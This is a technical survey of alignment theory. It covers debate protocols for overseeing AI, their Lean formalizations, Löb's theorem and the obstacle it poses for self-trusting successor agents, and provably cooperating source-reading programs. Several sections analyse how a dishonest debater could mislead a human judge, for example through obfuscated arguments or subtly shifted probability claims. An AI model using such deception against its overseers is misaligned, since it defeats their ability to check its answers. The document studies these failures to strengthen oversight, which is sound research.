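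*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies how much of the debate the judge has to read. For a function computed by a circuit of simple gates, Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the value of that gate and the values of its two inputs. This takes log₂(size) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates.

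The same trick, applied to the judge's own computation, proves that the functions decidable by reading O(log n) bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly (PSPACE with a polynomial amount of extra advice for each input length). The circuit bound is ready to check, since circuits are finite objects and easy to define. The PSPACE/poly result can't be checked until a library defines that class.

### Doubly-efficient debate

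In the 2018 theorem, an honest debater such as Bob may need exponential time to work out which half of an enormous computation is false, and real AI systems can't do that. The judge in that theorem is also an algorithm with fixed answers, whereas people disagree with each other and with themselves. The 2023 paper addresses both problems. Its protocol is "doubly efficient", meaning that the honest debaters run in polynomial time and the judge needs far less time than that.

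The protocol models human judgment as an oracle, a black box O that takes an l-bit question and returns 1 or 0. Its replies are random and independent of each other, and each question has its own probability of a 1. A machine M represents a set of instructions and can consult O as it runs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. One instruction is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, and human raters judge whether a study has such a flaw. The right answer to the whole question is defined as the one M gives with probability above 2/3 when it consults O.

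Small errors about the oracle can add up over a long computation. If M consults it T times, changing each probability by 1/T could change the final result completely. The theorem therefore assumes that M is not too sensitive. M is K-Lipschitz at O if, for any other oracle O′,

supₓ |P[M with O accepts x] − P[M with O′ accepts x]| < K · sup_z |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|,

where x ranges over inputs and z over questions to the oracle. The word "other" is essential here. If O′ could equal O, the condition would require 0 < 0 and no machine would satisfy it.

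The debate produces the transcript of M one bit at a time. Let d be 150K, rounded up. Each round goes as follows:

1. Alice states a probability p that the next bit is 1. If M is consulting the oracle at this point, p is her estimate of how likely raters are to say yes.
2. Alice gets a random number between 0 and 1 from a separate copy of Bob, and Bob gets one from a separate copy of Alice. They add the two and keep the fractional part. If either debater is honest, the result is uniformly random, because the copies can't communicate.
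3. The next bit is 1 if this number is at most p, and 0 otherwise.
4. Bob can accept the step or stop the debate. If he stops it, the judge puts the question to the oracle r = 192d² ln 100 times. Bob wins if the share of 1s differs from p by at least 1/(4d), and otherwise Alice wins.

If Bob never stops the debate, the last bit of the transcript is the verdict. In the caffeine example, Alice might say that raters would find a flaw in a certain study with probability 3/4. If Bob objects, the study goes to actual raters, and Alice wins if about three quarters of them find a flaw. Using separate copies is called cross-examination. With language models, it only requires running the same model again without the earlier messages.

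Theorem 6.2 applies to any problem that a K-Lipschitz machine decides in time T with oracle questions of length l. It states that there is a debate protocol with cross-examination in which

- the honest debaters run in time O(K²T log T),
- the judge runs in time O(K² + l log T), and
- the judge consults the oracle O(K²) times.

The protocol has completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5. An honest Alice defending a true claim wins with probability at least 3/5, and a dishonest Alice defending a false claim wins with probability at most 2/5, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power.

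The theorem's main attraction is that if K stays constant, the number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the computation. But even for K = 1, the formula for r gives about 20 million judgments. Replacing the weaker bound in the proof with Hoeffding's inequality would divide that by six. Every machine is K-Lipschitz for some K of order T, but the theorem guarantees savings only if K grows more slowly than √T, so most of the work is in finding instructions that aren't sensitive to small errors.

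### The Lean proof

Irving announced a Lean 4 formalization of Theorem 6.2 together with the paper in November 2023. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (Irving, 2023), a thread on the Lean community's chat server, he calls the theorem fairly simple, and the paper says the main purpose of formalizing it was to learn Lean 4. The formalization is nevertheless a complete, computer-checked proof of a central result about debate.

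Reservoir's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* lists seven files. `Prob/Defs.lean` defines probability distributions, `Comp/Defs.lean` defines computations that can consult oracles, and `Comp/Oracle.lean` defines the computation model and the Lipschitz condition. The other four are in the `Debate` folder. `Protocol.lean` contains the protocol and the honest players, `Correct.lean` contains the final theorems, `Details.lean` contains the body of the proof, and `Cost.lean` covers the number of queries each player makes. Someone checking whether the statement is faithful can skip `Details.lean`, since Lean's kernel has checked the proof.

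The protocol itself is short. Written in plain words instead of Lean, one round is:

```
given the list y of bits so far:
  p := Alice's estimate for y
  if Bob accepts p, add a bit that is 1 with probability p
  otherwise stop and return the judge's verdict on p
```

The Lean theorem and the paper prove the same bounds, though Lean states them as completeness 3/5 and soundness 3/5, and the paper as 3/5 and 2/5. Soundness in the paper is the chance that the judge wrongly accepts a false claim, while in Lean it is the chance that the judge correctly rejects one. When Kevin Buzzard asked about the two numbers in the Lean theorem, Irving replied that all that matters is that they exceed 1/2. If they do, repeating the debate enough times and taking the majority verdict makes the chance of a wrong verdict as small as desired. With both at 3/5, Hoeffding's inequality shows that 350 repetitions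 bring that chance below 1 in 1,000.

Other differences change what the theorem covers.

| Difference from the paper | Cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Only oracle queries count as time | The debaters' running time between queries remains unchecked | The proof needs no machine model, and it still counts human judgments, the expensive resource |
| No space complexity | None for Theorem 6.2, which has no bound on memory | Fewer definitions |
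| In the Lipschitz condition, only the comparison oracle O′ varies, while the printed definition also ranges over all inputs | None | The theorem applies to a question even if the same instructions are too sensitive on other questions |
| The random numbers come from outside, not from copies of the debaters | Step 2 of the protocol remains unchecked | Every distribution is finite, so the proof avoids the integrability conditions that Irving found annoying in Mathlib's version |
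| Different constants | The paper's numbers remain unchecked | The paper recommends trusting the formal ones |

Of these omissions, running time matters most to the claim that the protocol is "doubly efficient". The Lean proof shows that the judge needs only a few human judgments, but only the paper proof supports the claim that honest debaters need polynomial time.

Another difference, which neither the paper nor the project's documentation mentions, matters more. The printed protocol can fail if M asks the same question repeatedly. Suppose M asks one question ten million times, and raters say yes half the time. M accepts only if the first five million replies contain at least 3,200 more yeses than the last five million. This happens by chance about 2 percent of the time, so the right answer is no. M also satisfies the Lipschitz condition with K = 1, because an oracle with a different probability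 of yes would affect both halves equally.

A dishonest Alice can claim a probability of 1/2 + 1/1200 throughout the first half and 1/2 − 1/1200 throughout the second. Each claim is well within the judge's tolerance of 1/600, so Bob gains nothing by objecting. But together the claims raise the expected difference to about 8,300, and Alice almost always wins. The paper's proof fails here because it compares the debate to a run of M with a single altered oracle, which must give the same question the same probability every time.

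The Lean version rules this out. At every step, Alice, Bob and the judge receive the complete list of earlier bits, so the question is different at every step. The comparison oracle can then treat the two halves differently, so under this definition the machine in the example needs a K above 1,000. The same change to the printed definition would repair the paper's theorem. Some machines that meet the printed condition would no longer qualify, but the protocol doesn't work without the change.

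The *debate* project depends on a 2024 version of Mathlib, according to its Reservoir page. Its proof is still valid, but anyone building on the project would probably start by updating it to a newer version of Mathlib.

### Obfuscated arguments

Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out a complete argument that people could check in principle. The 2018 recursion avoids this by expanding only the disputed part, but a dishonest debater can split a false claim into parts so that neither side can find the false part. Beth Barnes described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020.

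Alice might claim that a large number is prime when it is the product of two secret primes. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Both debaters can tell from a standard test that the number isn't prime, so Bob knows that one of her claims about the ranges is false. To find out which, he would have to factor the number, and no known classical algorithm does that efficiently.

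*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) lets Bob express uncertainty instead. Alice, the prover, splits the claim into q subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a joint probability distribution over their answers. Alice then chooses a subclaim to continue with and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. If she is right about the direction, she earns a reward proportional to the size of his error. After d rounds of splitting, human judgment settles the last claim. If Alice has hidden one false subclaim among many and can't find it herself, Bob can give each a small chance of being false, and Alice will struggle to show that any of these probabilities is wrong.

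Honest arguments have to be stable for this to work. A decomposition of a claim into subclaims is ρ-stable if, for every ε > 0, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever the answer to each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, however the errors are correlated. If the conclusion is a majority vote among studies and two thirds of them support it, ρ is about 4. If the conclusion needs all q subclaims to be true, as in a mathematical proof, ρ is q.

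The main theorem has two halves. Suppose that for all but a fraction γ of questions Alice can answer every subclaim, and that for all but a fraction γ the decomposition is ρ-stable. Then she has a strategy that earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average against any Bob, on a fraction 1 − 2γ of questions. This half is completeness. For soundness, take any strategy for Alice, honest or not. For every η > 0, there is a Bob who holds her average reward to at most

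P[Alice's answer is right] / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

using a circuit of size O(q·2³ᵠ·n·d²/η²) that can call on Alice's own strategy at each gate. Here n is the length of the question.

A second theorem combines the two halves. It assumes that Alice chooses her strategy first and Bob then responds to it, and that provability and stability fail on at most a fraction ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of questions. Under these assumptions, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly in every approximate equilibrium of this kind (a Stackelberg equilibrium).

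The soundness proof builds Bob by gradient descent. It starts with uniform probabilities and adjusts them whenever some test based on Alice's strategy can distinguish them from the true answers. A general bound on gradient descent limits the number of adjustments, so the resulting Bob is small. Each adjustment uses the true answers, which nobody has, so the proof shows that a good Bob exists but provides no practical way to find him.

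The 2025 preprint had an error in its main theorem. According to the July 2026 revision, the preprint defined stability with conditional probabilities, and the corrected definition uses the probability of each subclaim on its own. The acknowledgements thank Lean for rejecting Irving's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof, so he evidently tried to formalize at least part of it, but nobody appears to have published a formalization.

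The revised theorem is still underspecified, but the gaps seem minor, and it is probably only a few lines from being ready to check. It starts with any set of strategies and concludes that the set contains a good Alice. The proof takes a strategy that answers subclaims correctly and adds a rule for picking Bob's worst estimate. The new strategy might not be in the original set, so the theorem must also assume that the set is closed under such small additions. It also needs ρ ≥ 1, since otherwise Bob can gain by lying. Finally, the definition of a debate requires payoffs between −1 and 1, but with ρ = 4 the rewards can add up to almost 4/3.

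### A simpler protocol from 2026

The three researchers who found the error then worked with Brown-Cohen to design a simpler protocol. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice splits her claim into parts and commits to an answer for each. Bob checks how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers, and Alice loses at once if it is too sensitive. Otherwise, Bob picks a part at random and they continue with that one.

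The measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues show is equivalent to ρ-stability. Each subclaim i has a weight tᵢ ≥ 0, and any set of subclaims whose answers would change the conclusion if reversed together must have total weight at least 1. The weights are chosen to make their sum as small as possible. That sum is the sensitivity, and Alice loses if it exceeds ρ. Bob picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ divided by the sum.

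The soundness proof takes less than a page. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting her false answers would change it, so those answers have total weight at least 1, and Bob picks one with probability at least 1/ρ. The same argument applies in each later round. After d rounds, with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, Alice has either already lost or is defending a false claim before the human judge. With 99 subclaims per round, ρ = 4 and five rounds, the full tree has about 9.5 billion final claims, but each debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of exposing a lie. About 4,700 debates would expose it with 99 percent probability.

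This guarantee holds for every individual question, whereas the one for prover-estimator debate holds only on average. Honest play is also the best policy whatever the other side does, so Bob needn't adapt to Alice's strategy. Li and colleagues prove a matching lower bound on the order of ρᵈ queries for any method that treats human judgment as a black box. They also describe a 2026 alternative by Chen, Kalai and Xi that needs only one prover, but requires either a computation that tolerates some wrong oracle answers or an oracle with special algebraic structure.

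The soundness theorem is ready to check and would be a sensible next project for formalizing more of debate theory in Lean. It involves only finite distributions and a short induction, and the formalization could reuse the existing code for oracle queries. The formal version would have to state that ρ ≥ 1, because for smaller ρ the bound 1/ρᵈ exceeds 1. It would also have to specify what Bob does if no change in the answers could alter the conclusion, because all the weights are then zero and his probabilities are 0/0.

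### Training and human judgment

The alignment claim is that training AI systems to win debates will make them give right answers to questions that people can't check. The theorems don't cover most of this claim, because they are about which strategies exist and the equilibria of a game. Some work has begun on the separate problem of whether training finds those strategies.

Chen, Foster and Hazan (2023) give efficient learning algorithms for repeated games with very many possible moves, such as games played in natural language. In their setting, the debaters never need to learn how the judge decides, and the correctness of the equilibrium answer is an assumption. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who must learn what persuades the judge from one verdict per round.

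In the simplest example, a single yes-or-no question comes up T times, and Alice can support her answer with one of two arguments. The first makes the judge return the right answer whatever Bob replies. If she uses the second, the judge goes along with Bob's reply. Alice starts with a random answer and a random argument, and changes them only when she loses. With probability 1/4 she starts with the wrong answer and the second argument. If Bob then agrees with her, she wins every round and so never corrects her answer.

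Bob's objective in earlier work, to minimize his losses in the worst case, doesn't prevent this. In the worst case Alice has an unbeatable argument and Bob loses every round whatever he does, so every strategy is optimal by that measure. The theorem is worded as though all optimal debaters do badly, with at least T/4 mistakes on average, but the proof shows only that some do. The stronger reading is false, because a Bob who always contradicts Alice is also optimal, and against him she loses only 1.5 rounds on average before she settles on the right answer.

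A better objective is regret, which ignores the rounds that Bob could not have won. The number of wrong answers is at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets. In another example, however, opponents who minimize their worst-case regret can still be wrong in half of all rounds, while cooperating debaters would be wrong at most once.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models with reinforcement learning in what they describe as the first end-to-end test of prover-estimator debate. They report misaligned incentives even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which doesn't guarantee that reinforcement learning reaches an equilibrium.

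Using the protocol with people also requires assuming that human judgment behaves like the oracle. In Theorem 6.2, the right answer is whatever M concludes from the raters' replies. If 90 percent of raters would wrongly call a good study flawed, an honest Alice says 0.9 and wins, and the protocol has worked as the theorem states. Real people's replies may also depend on the order of the questions or on how persuasive the debaters are, whereas the oracle's probabilities depend only on the question.

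The honest debaters must also predict those probabilities accurately. In the printed proof, Alice's estimates must be within 1/(8d) of the true probabilities, which for K = 1 is less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The judge's errors can also multiply the debaters' mistakes during learning. Lechner and colleagues construct problems in which debaters make at most D mistakes if the judge is always right, but a number proportional to kD if the judge errs k times. In ordinary online learning, k false labels add only about k mistakes plus lower-order terms.

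In the discussion under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), an AI Alignment Forum summary of the protocol, Irving acknowledged that systematic human bias can undermine debate regardless of the protocol. He added that Bob must know roughly what Alice knows. A much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob cannot answer.

Barnes praised the technical work in the same discussion but said it should not much change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. A protocol can always stay safe by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but her concern was that it would also reject honest ones. Stability excludes any argument in which small errors accumulate, including long chains where every step has to hold. Irving agreed, and the paper leaves open how often honest arguments can be made stable. It suggests that debaters could avoid this problem for mathematical subclaims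 by proving them in Lean and debating only the rest.

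## Löb's theorem, self-trust and agents that read each other's code

Debaters who settle a subclaim with a Lean proof assume, usually without saying so, that any sentence with a proof is true. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, limits how much of this assumption a formal theory can prove about itself. Alignment researchers have used it to argue that an AI system that acts only on proofs will have trouble justifying a successor that does the same. They have also used it to show that two programs that can read each other's source code will cooperate in a game where standard theory predicts that they won't.

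### The theorem and its proof

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. Kurt Gödel showed how to code sentences and proofs as numbers, which makes it possible to write sentences of PA about PA's own proofs. Write ⊢ φ if PA proves the sentence φ, and □φ for the arithmetical sentence that some number codes a proof of φ. Löb's theorem states:

if ⊢ □φ → φ, then ⊢ φ.

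So PA can prove "if φ has a proof, then φ is true" only when it can prove φ. Let φ be 0 = 1. PA doesn't prove 0 = 1, so the first half of "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1" is false, which makes the whole sentence true. But PA can't prove this sentence, because by Löb's theorem it would then also prove 0 = 1. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that PA can't prove its own consistency.

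The proof uses three facts about □, known as the derivability conditions:

- Necessitation: if ⊢ φ, then ⊢ □φ.
- Distribution: ⊢ □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ).
- Internal necessitation: ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

Necessitation holds because a proof is finite and PA can verify each step. Internal necessitation is the same fact proved inside PA, and proving it takes by far the most work.

The other ingredient is Gödel's method for building sentences that refer to themselves. It provides a sentence ψ with ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), so ψ amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then φ". Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein's *Löb's Theorem* (2016) uses the existence of Santa Claus as φ. With "true" in place of "provable", the sentence would prove that Santa Claus exists, which is Curry's paradox. With "provable", the argument needs the extra hypothesis □φ → φ:

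1. ⊢ ψ → (□ψ → φ), which is half of the equivalence.
2. ⊢ □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), by necessitation.
3. ⊢ □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), by distribution.
4. ⊢ □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), by distribution again.
5. ⊢ □ψ → □φ, because internal necessitation supplies □□ψ.
6. ⊢ □ψ → φ, by the hypothesis.
7. ⊢ ψ, by the other half of the equivalence.
8. ⊢ □ψ, by necessitation.
9. ⊢ φ, from steps 6 and 8.

### The formal versions

Bailitis (2024), in *Löb's Theorem*, proved the theorem in Isabelle, using Lawrence Paulson's formal proof of the incompleteness theorems. The statement is short:

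```
assumes "ground_fm α" and "{} ⊢ PfP «α» IMP α"
shows   "{} ⊢ α"
```

The first condition says that α has no free variables. `PfP «α»` is □α, and `{} ⊢` means provable without assumptions. The theory is a set theory of finite sets instead of PA. The proof follows the nine steps above closely and takes about a page, because Paulson had already done the work needed for internal necessitation. When Bailitis tried to build a suitable □ for PA from scratch in Coq, internal necessitation was the only condition left unproved.

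*Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Coq* (Bailitis, 2024), which describes that attempt, also shows how a formal version could go wrong. Many formulas express "φ is provable", and some of them don't satisfy Löb's theorem. One example is □′φ, defined as "some number codes a proof of φ and does not code a proof of 0 = 1". A proof has only one conclusion, so if PA is consistent, □ and □′ are true of the same sentences. But □′(0 = 1) contradicts itself, so PA proves that it is false. PA therefore proves □′(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, yet it doesn't prove 0 = 1. Bailitis uses a trick of this kind, due to Andrzej Mostowski, to show that it isn't enough for a formula to be true of the right sentences. Readers of a formal version of Löb's theorem therefore have to check how it defines □.

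The Lean library *Foundation*, by Shogo Saitou and Mashu Noguchi, contains Gödel's two incompleteness theorems. It also has a part on provability logic, the modal logic in which □ is an operator and Löb's theorem is a basic law.

Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein worked in Agda, a proof assistant that is also a programming language. Their theorems are about small type theories instead of arithmetic. In a type theory, □X → X is the type of an interpreter, which takes the code of a program and runs it. If Löb's theorem holds in a language where every program halts, the language can't contain its own interpreter. Their shortest version is 12 lines long, but it only shows that a tiny language stays consistent when Löb's theorem is added as a rule. Longer versions derive the theorem, one by assuming that a program can quote its own source code.

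### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to self-improving AI in a 2013 draft. The post announcing the draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, introduces "tiling" agents, which approve building very similar agents that approve similar agents in turn.

Suppose agent A acts on proofs in a theory T that is at least as strong as PA. A is thinking of building B, which will take an action b only after finding a proof in T of Safe(b), the sentence that b either achieves the goal or changes nothing. A doesn't know which actions B will choose. If A could work out every one of them in advance, there would be little reason to build B. So A has to reason from B's design, and from now on □ means provability in T:

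- A knows that if B takes b, then □Safe(b).
- A wants to conclude that if B takes b, then Safe(b).

The missing step is □Safe(b) → Safe(b). If T proved this for every action b, then by Löb's theorem T would prove that every action is safe, including harmful ones. A can take the step only for actions that T already proves safe.

This argument is a rigorous corollary of Löb's theorem. It rules out the most straightforward way to justify B but not every alternative, and most of the draft is about alternatives.

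The simplest approach is to give A a stronger theory than B. If A's theory contains □φ → φ as an axiom for every φ, A can approve an agent that uses T. But each generation then has a weaker theory than the one before, so the sequence must end after finitely many generations. Starting from an infinitely tall tower of theories doesn't help, because every descending path through it is finite.

Another idea is to loosen the test so that OK(b) means that b is safe or that OK(b) is provable. The parent can then accept a successor's proof of OK(b) without trusting T. But □OK(b) → OK(b) holds by definition, so Löb's theorem gives a proof of OK(b) for every b, and the agent will do anything.

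Two of the draft's workarounds come with consistency proofs. The first uses an infinite sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, in which each theory has an axiom for trusting the next one. Without restrictions this is inconsistent, because an agent using T₀ could shift all its own proofs up by one and end up trusting T₀. The draft therefore adds a guard to the axiom of Tₙ:

if n does not code a contradiction in ZF, then (φ is provable in Tₙ₊₁) → φ.

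ZF is the usual set theory. PA can verify the guard for any particular n, but not for all n at once, since that would amount to proving ZF consistent. The sequence of theories never ends, and every theory in it is as strong as T. But T₀ also proves that the guard fails for some n. An agent that reasons in T₀ can trust its successor, but it will also believe that ZF is inconsistent, which is almost certainly false.

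The second workaround adds a constant κ to T, which stands for some natural number that the agent can't identify. A new axiom states that if κ > 0 and φ is provable in this same theory, then φ is true with κ − 1 in place of κ. The theory is consistent because the natural numbers satisfy its axioms for every value of κ, which can be shown by induction. At κ = 0 the new axiom holds trivially. If the axioms hold at κ = n, then everything the theory proves is true at κ = n, which is what the new axiom requires at κ = n + 1. If a successor proves that an action is safe for κ steps, its parent can then conclude that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. Since κ can be arbitrarily large, these agents can tile, though it is unclear what κ would mean to a real agent.

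The proof that the theory with κ is consistent looks ready to check, since Foundation has the arithmetic and the argument is a short induction. The proof that agents using the theory can tile is more technical, and the draft's version contained several typos.

The draft has no such theorem for agents that reason with probabilities. It summarizes a result about theories that assign probabilities to statements about their own probabilities, and notes that nobody had yet turned this into an agent. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in the same year that the obstacle doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoners. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility, but describes them as sketches, so there is not yet a proof to check. Logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical sentences, do have a self-trust theorem.

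Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar came closest to formalizing self-trust. In 2015 they implemented a principle of the form "if φ is provable, then φ" in the proof assistant HOL4. To get around Löb's theorem, they added an assumption from set theory, that a large cardinal exists, which makes the trusting system stronger than the one it trusts. They also extended the method to systems that replace themselves by assuming an infinite hierarchy of such cardinals.

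### Is it a bad definition of trust?

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the draft defines trust badly. If A trusts B only when A can prove in T that B's conclusions are true, then A can't trust itself either, yet A acts on its own proofs. According to the post, every reasoner must believe, outside its formal logic, that the logic fits the world, and must test this belief against experience. Once A believes this about T, the belief covers proofs in T from any source, including B.

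In the comments below the post, one reader repeatedly asked what such an agent would do differently. If the belief doesn't affect A's decisions, A is the same as the agent in the draft and has the same problem. If it does affect them, A is using a stronger theory, T plus "T is sound". A can then approve an agent that uses T, but not a copy of itself. If the belief is that the whole system is sound, including this belief, the system is inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

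The post's author answered that A needs to trust only B's proofs, whatever else B believes, as long as both accept only proofs in T. That seems right when A delegates a single task, such as proving a theorem, but it doesn't help with tiling. When B builds a third agent C, B approves C because it believes that T is sound, and it has no proof in T that justifies the approval. A's trust in proofs in T therefore doesn't cover B's decision to approve C.

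The stronger part of the objection is that an agent should learn from evidence whether its logic is sound. That is a reason to work on probabilistic agents, but the theorem about proof-based agents still holds.

### FairBot

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so standard game theory predicts that both will defect.

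In the open-source version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players are programs that can read each other's code before choosing. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would defect against a copy with one extra comment. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) study a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If PA is sound, no program can exploit FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it.

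It is harder to see what FairBot does against another FairBot. Each seems to be waiting for the other, and Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked got the answer wrong or gave an invalid argument for it. In fact they cooperate. Let A be the sentence that the first FairBot cooperates and B the sentence that the second one does. From the two programs' code, PA proves

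□B → A and □A → B.

If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, so PA also proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B. Each program finds a proof of this kind and cooperates. The argument doesn't depend on the programs being identical, so it also works for versions in different programming languages. No similar argument shows that the programs defect, because neither looks for a proof of defection.

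FairBot's weakness is that it also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates and that FairBot could exploit without penalty. PrudentBot avoids this with a second test. It cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent.

Barasz and colleagues call such programs modal agents, since their choices depend only on which statements about their opponents are provable. Provability logic gives a mechanical procedure for working out what they do. The procedure evaluates every statement at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on, and counts □φ as true at a level if φ is true at all lower levels. At level 0, every □φ is true, since there are no lower levels. The values eventually stop changing, and the final values show what the programs do.

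| Program and opponent | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |

The second row shows why PrudentBot needs PA+1. FairBot defects against DefectBot only because its search for a proof fails, and PA can't prove that the search fails without assuming its own consistency. PA+1 adds that assumption, which excludes level 0. If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, it would defect against FairBot.

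Two members of the team wrote a program that checks the paper's results. This is useful evidence, but the program is ordinary software without a proof-checking kernel. A. M. Berns has since formalized the modal agents in Lean.

### Searches with a limit

FairBot as defined above can't run on a computer, because it may have to look through infinitely many proofs. Barasz and colleagues remark that bounded versions of Löb's theorem exist and that, with the right parameters, all their theorems carry over to agents with limited searches. Critch worked out the details. Write □ₖφ if φ has a proof of at most k characters. Suppose p(k) is a statement about a number k, f is a computable function that grows fast enough, and

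⊢ for all k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k).

Then PA proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. For FairBot with a limit of k characters, p(k) is the statement that it cooperates with itself, and f(k) = k. The hypothesis holds because FairBot finds any proof of p(k) within its limit and then cooperates. So FairBot cooperates with itself whenever k is large enough.

The proof repeats the nine steps and keeps track of lengths. One proof of fixed length can cover all values of k. Applying it to a particular k requires writing k down, which takes about log k digits, so the resulting proof fits easily within k characters once k is large.

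Critch leaves some of the groundwork unproved. Bounded internal necessitation states that if φ has a proof of k characters, then PA can prove this fact in at most E(k) characters, for some function E. He argues only informally that E(k) should be roughly proportional to k. He also states the condition for one sentence at a time but uses it for a family of sentences at once. A further theorem extends cooperation to different programs that follow the same principle of fairness. It allows "any function" f between certain bounds, but a step in the proof needs f to be increasing. None of these gaps is hard to repair, but checking the theorem by computer in 2016 would have required new libraries, since nobody had formalized bounded provability.

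### Open-source game theory in Lean

Two projects from 2026 formalize this part of game theory in Lean. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* covers nine programs, which form 45 pairs, counting each program against itself. People wrote the original proofs of the outcomes, and an AI pipeline then proved 40 of the 45 again on its own.

The value of such a check depends on how the formalization treats the search for proofs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines everything, although it would have been easier to declare a symbol □ₖ, assume bounded Löb as an axiom and derive every outcome from there. The programs in the paper search for proofs in PA with two extra constants, for cooperating and defecting. In Lean, a search with limit k succeeds exactly if there is a derivation with at most k symbols, counting the symbols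 at every step. The theorems establish what the search would find without Lean ever running it, since the search is finite but too long to be practical.

The project uses no `sorry` and only Lean's three standard axioms. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* makes the same condition an automatic test for another game-theory file. AI agents wrote most of the project's approximately 159,000 lines over two months, but a reader who wants to know what the theorems mean can concentrate on ten definitions. Bounded internal necessitation takes up 96,000 of the lines. Duclaux and colleagues prove it with a polynomial of degree 16, where Critch had expected a linear function. The higher degree is still enough because the argument applies the result only to proofs whose length is a power of log k, and any such power is eventually smaller than k.

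"Eventually" can require a very large k. The sixteenth power of log₂ k stays above k until k reaches about 3 × 10³². The programs may well cooperate at much smaller limits, but nobody has calculated the threshold.

Fixing the definitions also settled some questions that had been open partly because they were underspecified. In 2022, Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell asked what happens when DupocBot, another name for bounded FairBot, meets its mirror image CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. They did not specify a proof system. Duclaux and colleagues chose one in which cooperating and defecting play symmetric roles. Swapping the two throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so a program and its mirror image must take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates.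 The argument doesn't directly apply to proof systems without this symmetry.

They also corrected an example from the same 2022 paper, about a program called DIMCID that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch, Dennis and Russell said that it cooperates with CooperateBot. But a proof that DIMCID defects also proves that conditional, since a conditional with a false first half is true. Finding such a proof therefore makes DIMCID defect, so by bounded Löb it is provable for large k that DIMCID defects, and it does so against every opponent.

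Of the 78 pairings among the project's 12 main programs, 69 have a proved outcome. In the other nine, one program's choice depends on whether it can prove that another program's search fails. Every failed search has a proof that it failed, such as a list of all the short proofs with a note that none of them works, but such a proof may exceed the limit on proof length. Whether it fits depends on how many symbols PA needs to prove that it has no contradiction of length up to n. Duclaux and colleagues show that if the proofs fit in these cases, then about n symbols are enough, and as far as they know, whether about n symbols are enough is an open question. The Lean theorems for the nine pairings state both possibilities.

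PrudentBot has the same problem. If both its tests have the limit k, whether it cooperates with itself or with DupocBot depends on the open question, although the unbounded version cooperates with itself and FairBot. A much larger limit for the second test would probably restore cooperation, because the long list of failed proofs would then fit within it. Barasz and colleagues may have meant this by the right parameters, but their remark is not precise until someone specifies those parameters.

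### From source code to AI systems

FairBot is used to argue that AI systems able to inspect each other could cooperate without repeated dealings or outside enforcement. The theorem needs an exhaustive search, since it assumes that the program cooperates whenever a short enough proof exists. With ten symbols and a proof limit of 100 symbols, there are already 10¹⁰⁰ strings to try. A real system would search selectively and might miss the proof, in which case the theorem would not apply. The programs in these theorems are also only a few lines long. Other systems can read a language model's weights if its developer releases them, but nobody knows how to write a short proof of what the model will do in a new situation.

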